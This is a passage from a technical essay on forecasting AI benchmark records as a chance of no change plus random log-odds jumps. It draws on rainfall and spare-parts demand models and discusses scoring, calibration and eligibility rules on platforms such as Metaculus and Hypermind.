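| Two | 73.2% | 1% | 6% | 26% |
| Three or more | 78.7% or higher | below 0.1% | 1% | 24% |

At three months there is a 65% chance of no change, 28% of one jump and 7% of more than one, so the median score is still 60%. At twelve months the median is 73.2%, but the chance of at most one jump is 49.3%, just under half, and if the closing date were a week earlier the median would be 66.9%. The median is this sensitive because the forecast makes every jump the same size, and the sensitivity disappears once the sizes vary.

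### The distribution function

Write L(s) for the log-odds of a score s, N for the number of new records before the closing date, and X₁, X₂, … for the jumps in log-odds. The final record M(D) then satisfies

L(M(D)) = L(m) + X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

The right-hand side is the sum of N random amounts, where N is also random. N has a Poisson distribution with mean μ = λh, where λ is the record rate and h is the horizon. The cumulative distribution F(y), the chance that the record ends at y or lower, follows in three steps.

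1. The chance of exactly k new records is e^(−μ) μᵏ/k!.
2. After k jumps, the record is at most y if the jumps add up to no more than L(y) − L(m). Call the chance of this Gₖ(y).
3. Multiplying the two and adding over all k gives F(y) = Σ e^(−μ) (μᵏ/k!) Gₖ(y) for y ≥ m. Below m, F(y) = 0.

With no new records the sum of the jumps is zero, so G₀(y) = 1. Every jump is positive, so at y = m all the other terms vanish and F(m) = e^(−μ). This is the point mass p₀. Taking it out of the sum leaves

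F(y) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) H(y),

where H is the distribution of the final record if at least one new record falls. The chance that the record passes a threshold y is (1 − p₀)(1 − H(y)). In the example, passing 70% within three months takes two jumps and has a chance of 7%.

The derivation assumes that the waits between records are independent of the size of the jumps, and that the rate of new records stays constant as the score rises. The roughly constant gaps that Erdil and Sevilla found support a constant rate on a benchmark where scores are far from the ceiling, but not on one where they are near it. If later jumps tend to be smaller, the forecaster can shrink them in Gₖ without changing p₀.

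A forecaster can also start by forecasting B, the best new score published before the closing date. The final record is then the larger of m and B, and p₀ is the chance that B does not beat m. *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model* (2015) treats rainfall this way. It starts with a continuous distribution that extends below zero and moves all the probability below zero to zero, so the chance of a dry day needs no separate model.

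Suppose B has a median of 55.2% and its log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The record then has a 65% chance of staying at 60%, and the forecast has a 75th percentile of 63.3% and a 90th of 70.0%. This version suits someone who has seen the scores of failed attempts. It is less convenient when news affects only the timing. For example, if a laboratory postpones a launch, p₀ should rise while H hardly changes, and this adjustment is easier to make when the two are specified separately.

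### Jumps of different sizes

Real jumps vary a great deal. A convenient choice is an exponential distribution, here with a mean of 0.3, under which small jumps are common and large ones rare. The logarithm of such a jump has a standard deviation of 1.28, a little more than the value of about 1 that Erdil and Sevilla fitted. For a total gain x above zero, the probability density is

f(x) = e^(−μ − x/a) √(μ/(ax)) I₁(2√(μx/a)),

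where a is the mean jump and I₁ is a modified Bessel function, which most statistical software can calculate. The table compares the results with those for equal jumps.

| Percentile | 3 months, equal jumps | 3 months, varying jumps | 12 months, equal jumps | 12 months, varying jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 25th | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.9% | 61.6% |
| 50th | 60.0% | 60.0% | 73.2% | 68.0% |
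| 75th | 66.9% | 62.9% | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| 90th | 66.9% | 70.4% | 78.7% | 84.2% |

With exponential jumps, the point mass at 60% stays the same, but the separate spikes at 66.9%, 73.2% and so on merge into one continuous curve. The average gain in log-odds is also unchanged, but the twelve-month median drops by five points because 63% of exponential jumps are smaller than the mean. A few very large jumps keep the average the same and raise the 90th percentile.

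At short horizons the curve is highest next to the point mass and falls from there. On the log-odds scale it forms a separate hump only when the expected number of records passes two, which takes 14 months in this example. After that the point mass keeps shrinking, and the hump moves upwards and becomes more symmetrical.

The lognormal jumps in Erdil and Sevilla's model have no such simple formula, but a short simulation can produce the forecast. Each run draws the number of new records from a Poisson distribution, draws a jump for each record, adds the jumps to L(m) and converts the total back to a score. After 10,000 runs, the share with no new records estimates p₀.

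### The same structure in rainfall

Statisticians had already worked out this distribution for rainfall. During the Second World War, a French group planning the use of hydroelectric reservoirs needed a mathematical description of river flow, and therefore of rainfall. *A Stochastic Description of Precipitation* (Le Cam, 1961) describes a version in which rain falls only in instantaneous showers. The number of showers in a week is Poisson with mean A, and the amount in each is random, so the week is dry with probability e^(−A). Étienne Halphen had suggested exponentially distributed amounts, which lead to the density above.

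Le Cam acknowledged two faults in the model. In dry places, weekly rainfall was far more skewed than exponentially distributed shower sizes allow. The model also treated each week's rain as independent of the next week's, whereas real showers cluster in storms. The remedy was to let the expected number of showers vary at random. Both faults have counterparts on benchmarks. A jump like o3's on FrontierMath would be very rare under an exponential distribution, and an uncertain or changing record rate makes quiet months more likely to follow quiet months.

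In the 1980s, the statisticians Tweedie and Jørgensen studied a more general version, in which the amounts follow a gamma distribution, which includes the exponential as a special case. Smyth (1996), in *Regression Analysis of Quantity Data with Exact Zeroes*, showed how to estimate all its parameters from totals alone, including one that had lacked a satisfactory method. Dunn (2004), in *Occurrence and quantity of precipitation can be modelled simultaneously*, applied such a family to rainfall, with dry and wet periods contributing to the same fit. The method could help a forecaster who knows a benchmark's record at the end of each quarter but not the individual jumps in between.

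Weather forecasters often model the two parts separately instead. In *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues (2007) used a regression for the chance of any rain and a gamma distribution for the cube root of the amount if it rained. They did this for each of nine weather models and averaged the results, giving more weight to the models that had recently done well.

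For Port Angeles, Washington, on 19 May 2003, all nine models predicted no rain. The combined forecast gave rain a 17% chance, with a median of zero and a 90th percentile of 0.03 inches. The station recorded 0.02 inches. A single forecast of zero would have been wrong, but the median of zero was reasonable because the full forecast allowed for some rain. For Bremerton on 26 January 2003, the chance of rain was 63% and the median was 0.03 inches. The median rises above zero when the chance of rain exceeds 50%. Over the two years of the test, the forecasts were well calibrated, with observed rainfall at or below the 90th percentile 91.1% of the time.

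This form is still in use. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026) writes the distribution of hourly rainfall as p₀ + (1 − p₀) times a mixture of two gamma distributions, which is the formula for F(y) with zero in place of m.

Lengthening the period is harder, because six dry hours in a row are more likely than they would be if the hours were independent. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) therefore uses a neural network to turn six hourly forecasts into one for the whole period. For a benchmark with a known, constant record rate, the monthly chances can simply be multiplied. An 87% chance of no change in each of three months gives 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 66%, for the quarter. If the rate is uncertain, the chance of no change over the quarter is higher.

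### When the median leaves today's record

The median equals today's record as long as the chance of no change is at least one half. In the Poisson model that means e^(−λh) ≥ 1/2. Taking logarithms gives the longest horizon at which this holds:

h = ln 2 / λ.

At 1.7 records a year, h is 0.41 years, or 4.9 months. At an average of one record a month, h is three weeks. The formula is the same as the one for the half-life of a radioactive atom. The value of h is shorter than the average wait, which is 7.1 months in the first example, because a few very long waits pull the average up.

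Any other percentile works the same way. The percentile a, written as a fraction, leaves today's value at h = ln(1/a)/λ.

| Percentile | Leaves the record after, at 1.7 records a year | Leaves the record after, at 12 records a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| 75th | 2.0 months | 9 days |
| 50th | 4.9 months | 3 weeks |
| 25th | 9.8 months | 6 weeks |
| 10th | 16 months | 10 weeks |

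The formula does not include jump sizes, so two people who agree on the record rate should give the same median for a three-month question, even if one expects enormous jumps and the other expects tiny ones. Uncertainty about the rate also matters little here. With six records in 3.5 years and the earlier formula for an unknown rate, the median stays at today's value for 5.1 months.

### Comparison with a trend line

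The usual alternative is to extend a line through past records. In the example, the average gain is 1.7 × 0.3 = 0.51 in log-odds a year. A line with this slope that starts from today's record gives the following forecasts.

| Horizon | Trend line | Median with equal jumps | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 61.0% | 60.0% | 87% |
| 3 months | 63.0% | 60.0% | 65% |
| 6 months | 65.9% | 66.9% | 43% |
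| 12 months | 71.4% | 73.2% | 18% |
| 24 months | 80.6% | 78.7% | 3% |
| 36 months | 87.4% | 87.1% | below 1% |

The trend line predicts a record of 61.0% after one month. The record can't be 61.0% if every jump is the same size, and if jump sizes vary, it has a 1.5% chance of landing within half a point of that score.

The line is unbiased, because it gives the exact average of the possible gains in log-odds at every horizon. But when a gain of zero is very likely and a gain of 0.3 is unlikely, that average is a small gain that almost never happens.

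Whether the trend line's 61.0% is a worse single-number forecast than the no-change forecast of 60.0% depends on the error measure. For one month with equal jumps, the trend line's average absolute error in log-odds is 74% larger, because it misses slightly in the 87% of cases where the record doesn't change. Its average squared error is 12% smaller, because squaring gives so much weight to the rare jumps. A forecaster who has to give one number needs to know which measure applies, and can derive either forecast from the mixed distribution.

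Trend lines become adequate when the forecaster expects several records before the closing date. Le Cam noted that as the expected number of showers A grows, the spread of total rainfall relative to its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√A, and the distribution approaches a normal one. The log-odds gain on a benchmark behaves the same way. With three expected records, the chance of no change is 5%. A benchmark that averages 1.7 records a year takes 21 months to reach three expected records, while one that averages a record a month takes three months.

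Even then, the line needs a wide band around it. In the example, one standard deviation either side of the line at 24 months runs from 70.5% to 87.9%. By then, the rate may also have changed or the benchmark may be close to its ceiling. A trend line may therefore never work well for a benchmark with few records.

Trend lines work better for averages over many benchmarks. Fifty benchmarks like the one in the example would together produce about seven records a month, so their average would climb fairly smoothly. It would still jump on days when one new model breaks many records at once.

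Le Cam also described how showers that become ever more frequent and smaller turn into a continuous drizzle, with some rain certain in every interval, however short. Over a few months, benchmark progress is more like a thunderstorm that may or may not arrive than the drizzle a trend line assumes.

### Fitting a line to a running maximum

The trend line in the comparison above had the correct slope, but a forecaster has to estimate the slope from the record's history. Ordinary regression works badly on a running maximum.

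Regression treats every reading as new evidence, but if a record stands for a year, the twelve monthly readings all repeat one result. Switching from monthly to weekly readings roughly halves the standard error that the software reports, even though nobody has published anything new. The errors also depend on each other. One exceptional result lifts the record above the fitted line and keeps it there until the line catches up, so a single surprise looks like many observations that agree.

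Some epidemiologists ran into this problem during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa when they fitted models to cumulative case counts. Like a record, a cumulative count depends on everything that came before it. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* warns that such data are unsuitable for standard least-squares fitting because neighbouring points are closely linked.

The effect on published results seems to have been large. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares 16 estimates of how many people each patient infected at the start of an outbreak. The typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower in models of cumulative counts than in models of separate counts, such as weekly new cases. This figure is rough because only five estimates used separate counts. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling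 of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, point out that this kind of overconfidence is dangerous because it hides the errors that come with it.

One partial fix is to fit only the results that set records, so that each record counts once. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) does this when relating the best models' general ability to their release dates. But a line through these results matches the record only on the days when a new one is set, and lies above it on all other days. With evenly spaced jumps of 0.3, the line is too high by 0.15 on average, or about 3.5 points at a score of 60%. Fitting the waits and the jumps separately avoids this problem.

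The date a forecaster starts work can also distort the slope. People tend to look at a benchmark when a new record has just made news. At 1.7 records a year, someone looking back over two years will count an average of 3.4 records from a random day but 4.4 from the day of a record, because the new record is always included. The slope between the ends of that second window is 29% too steep on average. Leaving out the record that prompted the forecast corrects the count.

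### Croston's method for intermittent demand

Stock controllers have a similar difficulty with spare parts, which may sell nothing for months and then a dozen at once. Many firms forecast demand by exponential smoothing, in which the new forecast is α times the latest month's demand plus (1 − α) times the old forecast. Suppose a customer buys 12 units every fourth month, an average of 3 a month, and α is 0.2. The forecast settles into a cycle in which it is 4.1 right after each sale and falls to 2.1 just before the next.

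In a 1972 paper, Croston explained why this leads to overstocking. A store usually reorders just after a sale, when the forecast is at its highest. Even when customers buy the same quantity at fixed intervals, stocks could reach double the amount needed. Snyder, Ord and Beaumont add in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items* (2010) that smoothing understates how variable the demand is.

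Croston's solution was to smooth the size of sales and the gap between them separately, and to update both only when a sale takes place:

new size estimate = α × latest size + (1 − α) × old size estimate,

new gap estimate = α × latest gap + (1 − α) × old gap estimate.

Dividing size by gap gives the demand per month. In the example that is 12/4 = 3 on every date, so the cycle disappears.

Later work found that dividing 12 months by the estimated gap between records gives a yearly rate that is biased upward, even if the gap estimate is right on average. For example, if the true gap is 4 months and the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or 5, the forecast averages 3.2 records a year instead of 3. The error can be much larger for a benchmark with a short history. If records form a Poisson process and a forecaster divides 1 by the average of three gaps, the estimated record rate is 50% too high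 on average. Counting the records in a window whose start and end do not depend on the records avoids this bias.

Another weakness of Croston's method is that it updates its estimates only when an event occurs, so three years without a record would leave the forecast unchanged. The forecaster has to account for the evidence from a long flat stretch separately.

In the 60% example, Croston's ratio is 0.3 divided by 7.1 months, or 0.0425 in log-odds a month, which is also the slope of the trend line. The method removes the distortion from starting just after an event, but it still gives an average that no single month is likely to match.

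Snyder and colleagues therefore argue for forecasting the whole distribution of demand. One model they tried on 1,046 car parts treats demand as a Poisson number of transactions of random size, which has the same mathematical form as a Poisson number of jumps of random size. They concluded that stock planning needs distributions that are more flexible than the plain Poisson and have averages that can change over time.

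### How the point mass gets smeared

Forecasters often replace the point mass with a smooth curve. Someone who trusts the trend line in the example might forecast next month's record with a bell curve centred on 61.0% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table compares this curve to the mixed distribution with varying jumps.

| Record after one month | Bell curve | Mixed distribution |
|---|---|---|
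| Below 60% | 31% | 0% |
| 60.0%, to the nearest tenth | 2% | 87% |
| Above 66% | 0.6% | 6% |

The curve has too much probability close to today's record and too little far above it. Widening the curve would better account for large jumps, but would put even more probability on scores below 60%.

A milder form of smearing spreads the chance of no change over a range of scores. Steinhardt did this in the MATH forecast by placing the 12th percentile at 55% when the record was 50.3%. This is reasonable if the forecaster means "little or no progress", but anyone who reads the numbers as a smooth curve will conclude that a record of 52% is about as likely as one of exactly 50.3%.

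Broad categories have a similar effect. In the example, the category from 60% to 65% contains 93% of next month's probability. A reader who spreads that probability evenly across the category will calculate a median of 62.7%, although the forecaster's median is 60.0%.

A group forecast can lose the point mass at the current score even when every member's forecast includes it. Suppose two people forecast the example benchmark three months ahead, assuming equal jumps. One expects 1.7 records a year, which gives a 65% chance of no change and a median of 60.0%. The other expects 3.4 a year, which gives a 43% chance of no change and a median of 66.9%. Averaging the two medians gives 63.5%, a score that both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 54% chance of no change and a median of 60.0%.

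## How can a forecast with a point mass be entered and scored?

Many forms for entering forecasts, and many rules for scoring them, assume a smooth curve. When a benchmark's record may not change, a forecaster may need to enter a mixed distribution instead. The forms can make a good forecast impossible to enter, and the scoring rules can favour a bad one.

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2022), in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*, describe the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as arguably the most widely used proper rules.

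The examples below use the earlier benchmark with a record of 60% and a closing date three months away. The chance that the record stays at 60% until then is 65.4%. To keep the sums short, we assume that otherwise it rises by exactly 6.9 points.

### An unlimited reward for a narrow spike

For a continuous forecast with density f, the log score is ln f(y), where y is the outcome. Higher scores are better. Suppose a forecaster spreads the 65.4% evenly over a band 0.01 points wide around today's record. The density there is 65.4 per point, so the forecaster scores 4.2 if the record doesn't change. Narrowing the band to 0.001 points raises that score to 6.5, and narrowing it further raises the score without limit.

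A worse forecaster can exploit this to get a better score whether or not the record rises. Suppose a rival believes there is only a 10% chance of no change but uses the 0.001-point band. If the record stays at 60%, the rival's density there is 100 per point, higher than the first forecaster's 65.4. If the record rises, the rival still scores better, because it put 90% of the probability on higher scores instead of 34.6%.

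The log score fails here because it requires a density, and a point mass has none because a single point has no width. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) calls this restriction a major drawback of the rule. The software described in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) offers the CRPS but not the log score for several distributions with point masses.

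### Scoring the exact value separately

The cleanest repair is to treat "no change" as an outcome of its own. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the log score relative to a reference measure, which specifies how much each set of outcomes counts. The usual choice is length. If we add one unit of weight at today's record, the score becomes

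- ln p₀ if the record does not change,
- ln(1 − p₀) + ln h(y) if it rises to y,

where p₀ is the stated chance of no change and h is the density of the new record if there is one. The width of a spike no longer matters. The table compares the same two forecasters, leaving out ln h(y) on the assumption that they agree about the size of the rise.

| Stated chance of no change | Score if no change | Score if the record rises | Average score |
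|---|---|---|---|
| 65.4% (correct) | −0.42 | −1.06 | −0.65 |
| 10% | −2.30 | −0.11 | −1.54 |

The correct forecast now has the better average. This rule combines a probability with a density, so the score depends on whether h is per percentage point or per unit of log-odds. But changing the unit shifts everybody's score by the same amount for a given outcome, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such a shift doesn't change which forecast is best.

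Another fix is to divide the range into bins and score the logarithm of the probability in the bin that contains the outcome. The score can't exceed zero, because no bin can hold more than 100% of the probability. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) note in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* that forecasting tournaments have commonly split continuous quantities into bins.

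Today's record, here exactly 60.0%, should have its own bin to keep the probability of no change separate from that of a small new record.

Software can also put a spike on the wrong side of a bin edge. Metaculus found such a bug in its tools for automated forecasters. On a question with answers from 0 to 20, a forecast that set every percentile from the 10th to the 90th at 12 ended up in the bin for 11.

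A platform can instead cap the density. This prevents unlimited rewards, but the cap is arbitrary. Metaculus once loosened its cap to allow distributions three times narrower. If the maximum density tripled, that change alone raised the highest possible log score by ln 3, or about 1.1.

### How the CRPS handles a point mass

The CRPS compares cumulative distributions, so it needs no density. For a forecast with distribution function F and an outcome y,

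CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The expression inside the integral is the squared error of the forecast that the outcome will be at or below x, known as the Brier score, and the integral adds it up over every threshold x. Walz and colleagues list three practical advantages: the rule accepts forecasts that mix point masses with continuous parts, its units are those of the outcome, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error.

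In the example, F is 0 below 60%, 0.654 from there to 66.9%, and 1 above that.

1. If the record stays at 60%, the correct value between 60% and 66.9% is 1. The forecast is off by 0.346 over 6.9 points, so its score is 0.346² × 6.9 = 0.83.
2. If the record rises to 66.9%, the correct value in that interval is 0. The forecast is off by 0.654, and its score is 0.654² × 6.9 = 2.95.
3. The average, weighted by the chances of the two outcomes, is 0.654 × 0.83 + 0.346 × 2.95 = 1.56 points.

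The next table sets this beside some simpler forecasts. The bell curve has the correct mean and standard deviation, 62.4% and 3.3 points.

| Forecast | CRPS if no change | CRPS if the record rises | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct mixed forecast | 0.83 | 2.95 | 1.56 |
| Bell curve | 1.43 | 2.92 | 1.94 |
| No change (60%) | 0 | 6.90 | 2.39 |
| Single value at the mean (62.4%) | 2.39 | 4.51 | 3.12 |

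The single value at the mean does worst, with exactly twice the expected score of the mixed forecast. It is wrong under both outcomes, while the no-change forecast is exactly right about two times in three. The bell curve does better than both single values because it expresses uncertainty, although it puts 23% of its probability on benchmark scores below 60%.

A contest that collects percentiles can use the weighted interval score. According to *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), this score approaches the CRPS as the number of intervals grows. The score still works when a point mass makes several percentiles equal.

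The CRPS is weak at penalizing overconfidence. If the true chance of no change is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score worsens by (p − q)² times the size of the possible rise. Someone who states 100% when the truth is 97% loses 0.006 points in this example. Under the log score with a separate outcome for no change, the same forecaster would receive an infinite penalty if the record changed. The log score is the better choice for a reader who mainly wants warning of unlikely jumps.

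The CRPS also depends on the scale. If it is calculated in percentage points, benchmarks with scores near the middle of the range tend to dominate the average CRPS across benchmarks. Calculating it in log-odds reduces this imbalance, as long as no score is exactly 0% or 100%.

### What Metaculus accepts

Metaculus takes numerical forecasts as curves. According to its current help page, users shape a bell curve with a slider and can add up to four curves with separate weights, although Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the limit as five. A forecaster can therefore put a narrow curve near today's record and a wide one above it.

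The narrow curve cannot become a point mass. The user jkraybill started the discussion *Closed lower bound questions are misleading in UI vs API*, and Sylvain Chevalier replied for Metaculus that the site does not support such spikes. Chevalier explained that scoring depends on the density at the outcome.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the rules for that density. The site rescales a question's range so that a flat forecast has a density of 1, adds a floor of 0.01 to every forecast, and caps the density at about 35. Metaculus' API documentation describes a similar limit. A standard forecast has 201 cumulative values, which define 200 bins, and no bin may hold more than 20% of the probability.

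On a question that runs from 0% to 100%, each bin is half a point wide and can hold at most 20% of the probability. A forecaster who wants to put 65.4% on today's record therefore has to spread it over at least four bins, or two points. Only the bin containing the outcome counts, so the probability in the other bins adds nothing to the score if the record stays. The entry with the best expected score puts 20% in today's bin and divides the other 80% among higher scores in proportion to the forecaster's beliefs about them. Anyone who reads that entry literally will think the forecaster expects a new record.

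A question writer can avoid this by starting the range just above today's record and leaving the lower bound open. Metaculus scores an outcome beyond an open bound like a yes-or-no question, using the total probability beyond that bound, so "no change" becomes an outcome with its own probability. The documentation sets a minimum of 0.1% for the probability below such a bound but lists no separate maximum. This works only until somebody sets a record while the question is open, because the new record then lies inside the range.

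Short benchmarks can also be forecast with discrete questions, such as how many of FrontierMath Tier 4's 41 problems will remain unsolved. Metaculus scores these by probability instead of density, and the limit per bin depends on the number of possible answers. One of the tests for the bug described above passes only if more than half the probability lands on a single value out of 21.

Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the life of the question. The chance of no change rises as the closing date approaches, so a forecaster who gives it 65% three months ahead and never updates will lose points to those who do, even if the original forecast was perfect.

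Questions about whether a record will pass a threshold need a further rule, because they can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the end. Without this rule, forecasters could gain by stating a probability near 100% at the start. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the planned close. An older copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an event with a 20% chance of happening in the first week and, if it doesn't happen then, a 5% chance at the end of the year. Without the rule, an honest forecaster averages +36 and one who states 99% at first averages +68. With the rule, the honest forecaster averages +56 and the other averages +48.

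### The cap on spread at Hypermind

Forecasters on the platform Hypermind had the opposite problem in 2021 and 2022, when predicting records on MATH and MMLU for a contest Steinhardt commissioned. Some complained that the interface capped the standard deviation of their forecasts. A single curve of limited width can't represent a point mass with a long upper tail, which needs both a narrow part and a wide part.

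In notes on MMLU, one forecaster wondered why the form's maximum score was so low. The forecaster later estimated a 40% chance that this cap was why the 2022 result fell outside the forecast's 90% range. On MATH, the forecaster had not reached the cap but would have given high scores more weight if the site had allowed several curves. Even with that change, the forecaster thought it 90% likely that the result would have been above the 95th percentile. The form therefore explains at most part of the error.

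### Choosing a baseline

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. In 2023 Metaculus analysed 88 resolved continuous questions related to AI, with 13,683 predictions from 1,114 users. The analysts rescaled each question's range to between 0 and 1, calculated the CRPS and averaged it over time.

| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Community prediction (a median that favours recent forecasts) | 0.096 |
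| Metaculus prediction (weighted by past performance and made more extreme) | 0.103 |
| Uniform forecast over the range | 0.172 |

The community's score was 44% lower (better) than the uniform forecast's. The analysts resampled the questions and estimated a probability of under 0.1% that the community would do as badly as the uniform forecast through bad luck. The community's forecasts were clearly better than uninformed guesses. But the questions also covered topics such as funding and laws, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts of record scores in particular.

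For a record score, the uniform forecast is too easy to beat because it ignores today's value. In the running example, a uniform forecast from 0% to 100% puts 60% of its probability on scores that cannot occur. Its expected CRPS is 9.98 points, or 0.0998 on the rescaled range. The no-change forecast's is 2.39 points, 76% lower, and making that forecast requires only looking up the current record. Metaculus did not report a no-change baseline, so its analysis can't show how much of the community's advantage came from knowing current values.

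Log scores have the same problem. Metaculus calls its flat baseline "pretty easy to beat". Its Baseline score for a continuous question with closed bounds is 50 times the natural logarithm of the density at the outcome. A forecaster who knows only that records can't fall could spread the probability evenly from 60% to 100%. That gives a density 2.5 times that of the flat forecast, so the forecaster earns about 46 points whatever the new record is. By comparison, the average Baseline score on continuous questions of all kinds was 13 in November 2023.

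However, removing the impossible scores from the baseline makes its expected CRPS worse. The uniform forecast from 60% to 100% has an expected score of 11.4 points, because its median is 80% and the record will probably still be 60%.

The no-change forecast is a better minimum standard. Its CRPS equals the amount by which the record rises, so it is easy to calculate and explain. It cannot be used with the log score, because it gives any new record a probability of zero and would receive an infinite penalty if one appeared.

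A stronger baseline is a mixed forecast built by a fixed recipe. The organiser could take the rate of new records from a fixed period before the question opened and the jump sizes from other benchmarks, ignoring announced launches. Anybody who beats this baseline over many questions has added something beyond base rates. In the example, a forecaster who exactly matches the correct mixed forecast would improve on the no-change forecast by 35% but show no skill relative to the mixed baseline.

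Organisers should compare average scores rather than count wins. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the Metaculus analysts, pointed out that a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a uniform forecast on only two rolls in three, because the rarer sums are less likely than the uniform forecast implies. Win counts are even more misleading for records. The no-change forecast beats the correct mixed forecast whenever the record doesn't change, which is 65.4% of the time, but still has the worse average. The difference in averages takes about 30 independent questions like the example to reach two standard errors, and more if one new model can break several of the records at once.

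### Checking calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A common test for numerical forecasts uses F(y), the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are continuous and correct, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving a flat histogram. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) therefore describes this histogram as a tool for continuous forecasts.

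A point mass breaks the test. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives no change a 65.4% chance on many questions and spreads the rest over a continuous range of higher scores. Each time the record stays, F(y) is exactly 0.654, and it can never be lower. The average percentile is then

0.654 × 0.654 + 0.346 × 0.827 = 0.71,

where 0.827 is the midpoint between 0.654 and 1. A perfectly calibrated forecaster appears to have underestimated progress. If the analyst instead uses the probability strictly below the outcome, every unchanged record counts as 0, the average falls to 0.29, and the same forecaster appears to have overestimated it. The choice between "below" and "at or below" can therefore determine the result of a test for bias based on percentiles, such as Prieto's test of Metaculus forecasts.

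A random tie-break solves this. If the record stays at today's value, the analyst draws a number uniformly between 0 and p₀ and uses it as the percentile. If the record changes, the analyst uses F(y) as usual. When the forecast is correct, the chance that the percentile is at most u is p₀ × (u/p₀) = u for any u up to p₀, and p₀ + (u − p₀) = u for any higher u. The percentiles are therefore evenly spread again, with an average of 0.5.

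Random draws add noise, which matters with only a few dozen questions. Dividing each unchanged record among the histogram's bars, in proportion to their overlap with the range from 0 to p₀, removes this noise. With ten bars and p₀ = 0.654, each of the first six bars gets 15.3% of the observation and the seventh gets 8.3%. Using the midpoint p₀/2 for every unchanged record also gives the correct average, but it leaves a spike in the histogram.

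An analyst can also check the two parts of the forecast separately. Across questions where the forecaster gave about a 65% chance of no change, the record should have stayed the same about 65% of the time. Where the record rose, the percentiles of the new records within h should be evenly spread. This check needs no tie-break and shows whether the forecaster misjudged the timing of records or the size of the jumps. However, it leaves fewer questions for each part.

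## How do closing dates, eligibility rules and noise affect the record?

Two forecasters can agree about what the laboratories have achieved and still disagree about the record on a given day. One may count a score that the other's rules exclude, or miss a result that no leaderboard lists. On the mathematics benchmark MATH in June 2022, moving the closing date by one day would have changed the record score by 43 points.

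### The MATH record on 30 June 2022

In August 2021, forecasters in a Hypermind contest commissioned by Steinhardt began predicting what the MATH record would be on 30 June 2022. The record was then 6.9%, and their combined estimate for June was 12.7%.

Google announced its model Minerva on the closing day, apparently by coincidence. The model scored 50.3% (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022), against a best published score of 6.9%. The jump was 2.61 in log-odds, nearly as large as the later o3 jump on FrontierMath. SiliconANGLE (2022) had an article about the model online by 16:43 New York time, when it was already 1 July in Tokyo, so a question that closed at midnight in Tokyo might have missed the result.

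The next table shows how a one-day change in the closing date would have affected three forecasts. The mixed forecast is an invented example dated 30 September 2021. It gives a 60% chance that the record stays at 6.9% and spreads the other 40% over higher scores, using an exponential distribution with an average gain of 10 points. Its log score treats "no change" as a separate outcome.

| Forecast | Closing on 29 June (record 6.9%) | Closing on 30 June (record 50.3%) |
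|---|---|---|
| No change (6.9%) | Exactly right | 43.4 points too low |
| Contest estimate (12.7%) | 5.8 points too high | 37.6 points too low |
| Mixed forecast, CRPS (lower is better) | 0.8 | 36.3 |
| Mixed forecast, log score (higher is better) | −0.5 | −7.6 |

If the contest had closed a day earlier, its forecasters would have appeared slightly too optimistic about AI. Yet that change should hardly have affected anyone's forecast. Under a Poisson model, a 60% chance of no record in 273 days becomes 60.1% in 272 days.

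An unlucky closing date explains only part of the error, however. The mixed forecast put the chance of a record of 50.3% or more at about one in 190, so it would have done just as badly on any closing date in the following weeks. Prieto, who tested Metaculus forecasts, likewise concluded that last-minute papers did not cause the largest misses.

An organiser can reduce the role of luck by scoring each forecast against the record on several dates. Over the 30 possible closing dates from 15 June to 14 July 2022, the mixed forecast's average CRPS is 18.6. If Google had published a day later, that average would have changed by only 1.2.

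### Which results count

The size of the MATH jump also depended on how many solutions per problem the rules allowed. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports a score of 33.6% with one solution per problem. If the rules had allowed only one, the record would have risen by 26.7 points instead of 43.4.

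Minerva had no calculator, whereas in August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, which lets the model write and run programs. Running programs makes it a different test, because a short program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. In early 2022, a comment under one Metaculus question ruled out calculators, but a reader of a later question on the same benchmark found no such rule in its text. People who have read different rules are forecasting different series of scores, even if they answer the same question.

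The rule about training data mattered most for the 2023 forecasts. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people judge individual steps in solutions written by an OpenAI model. They used these judgements to train a second model, a reward model, to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The combined system scored 78.2%.

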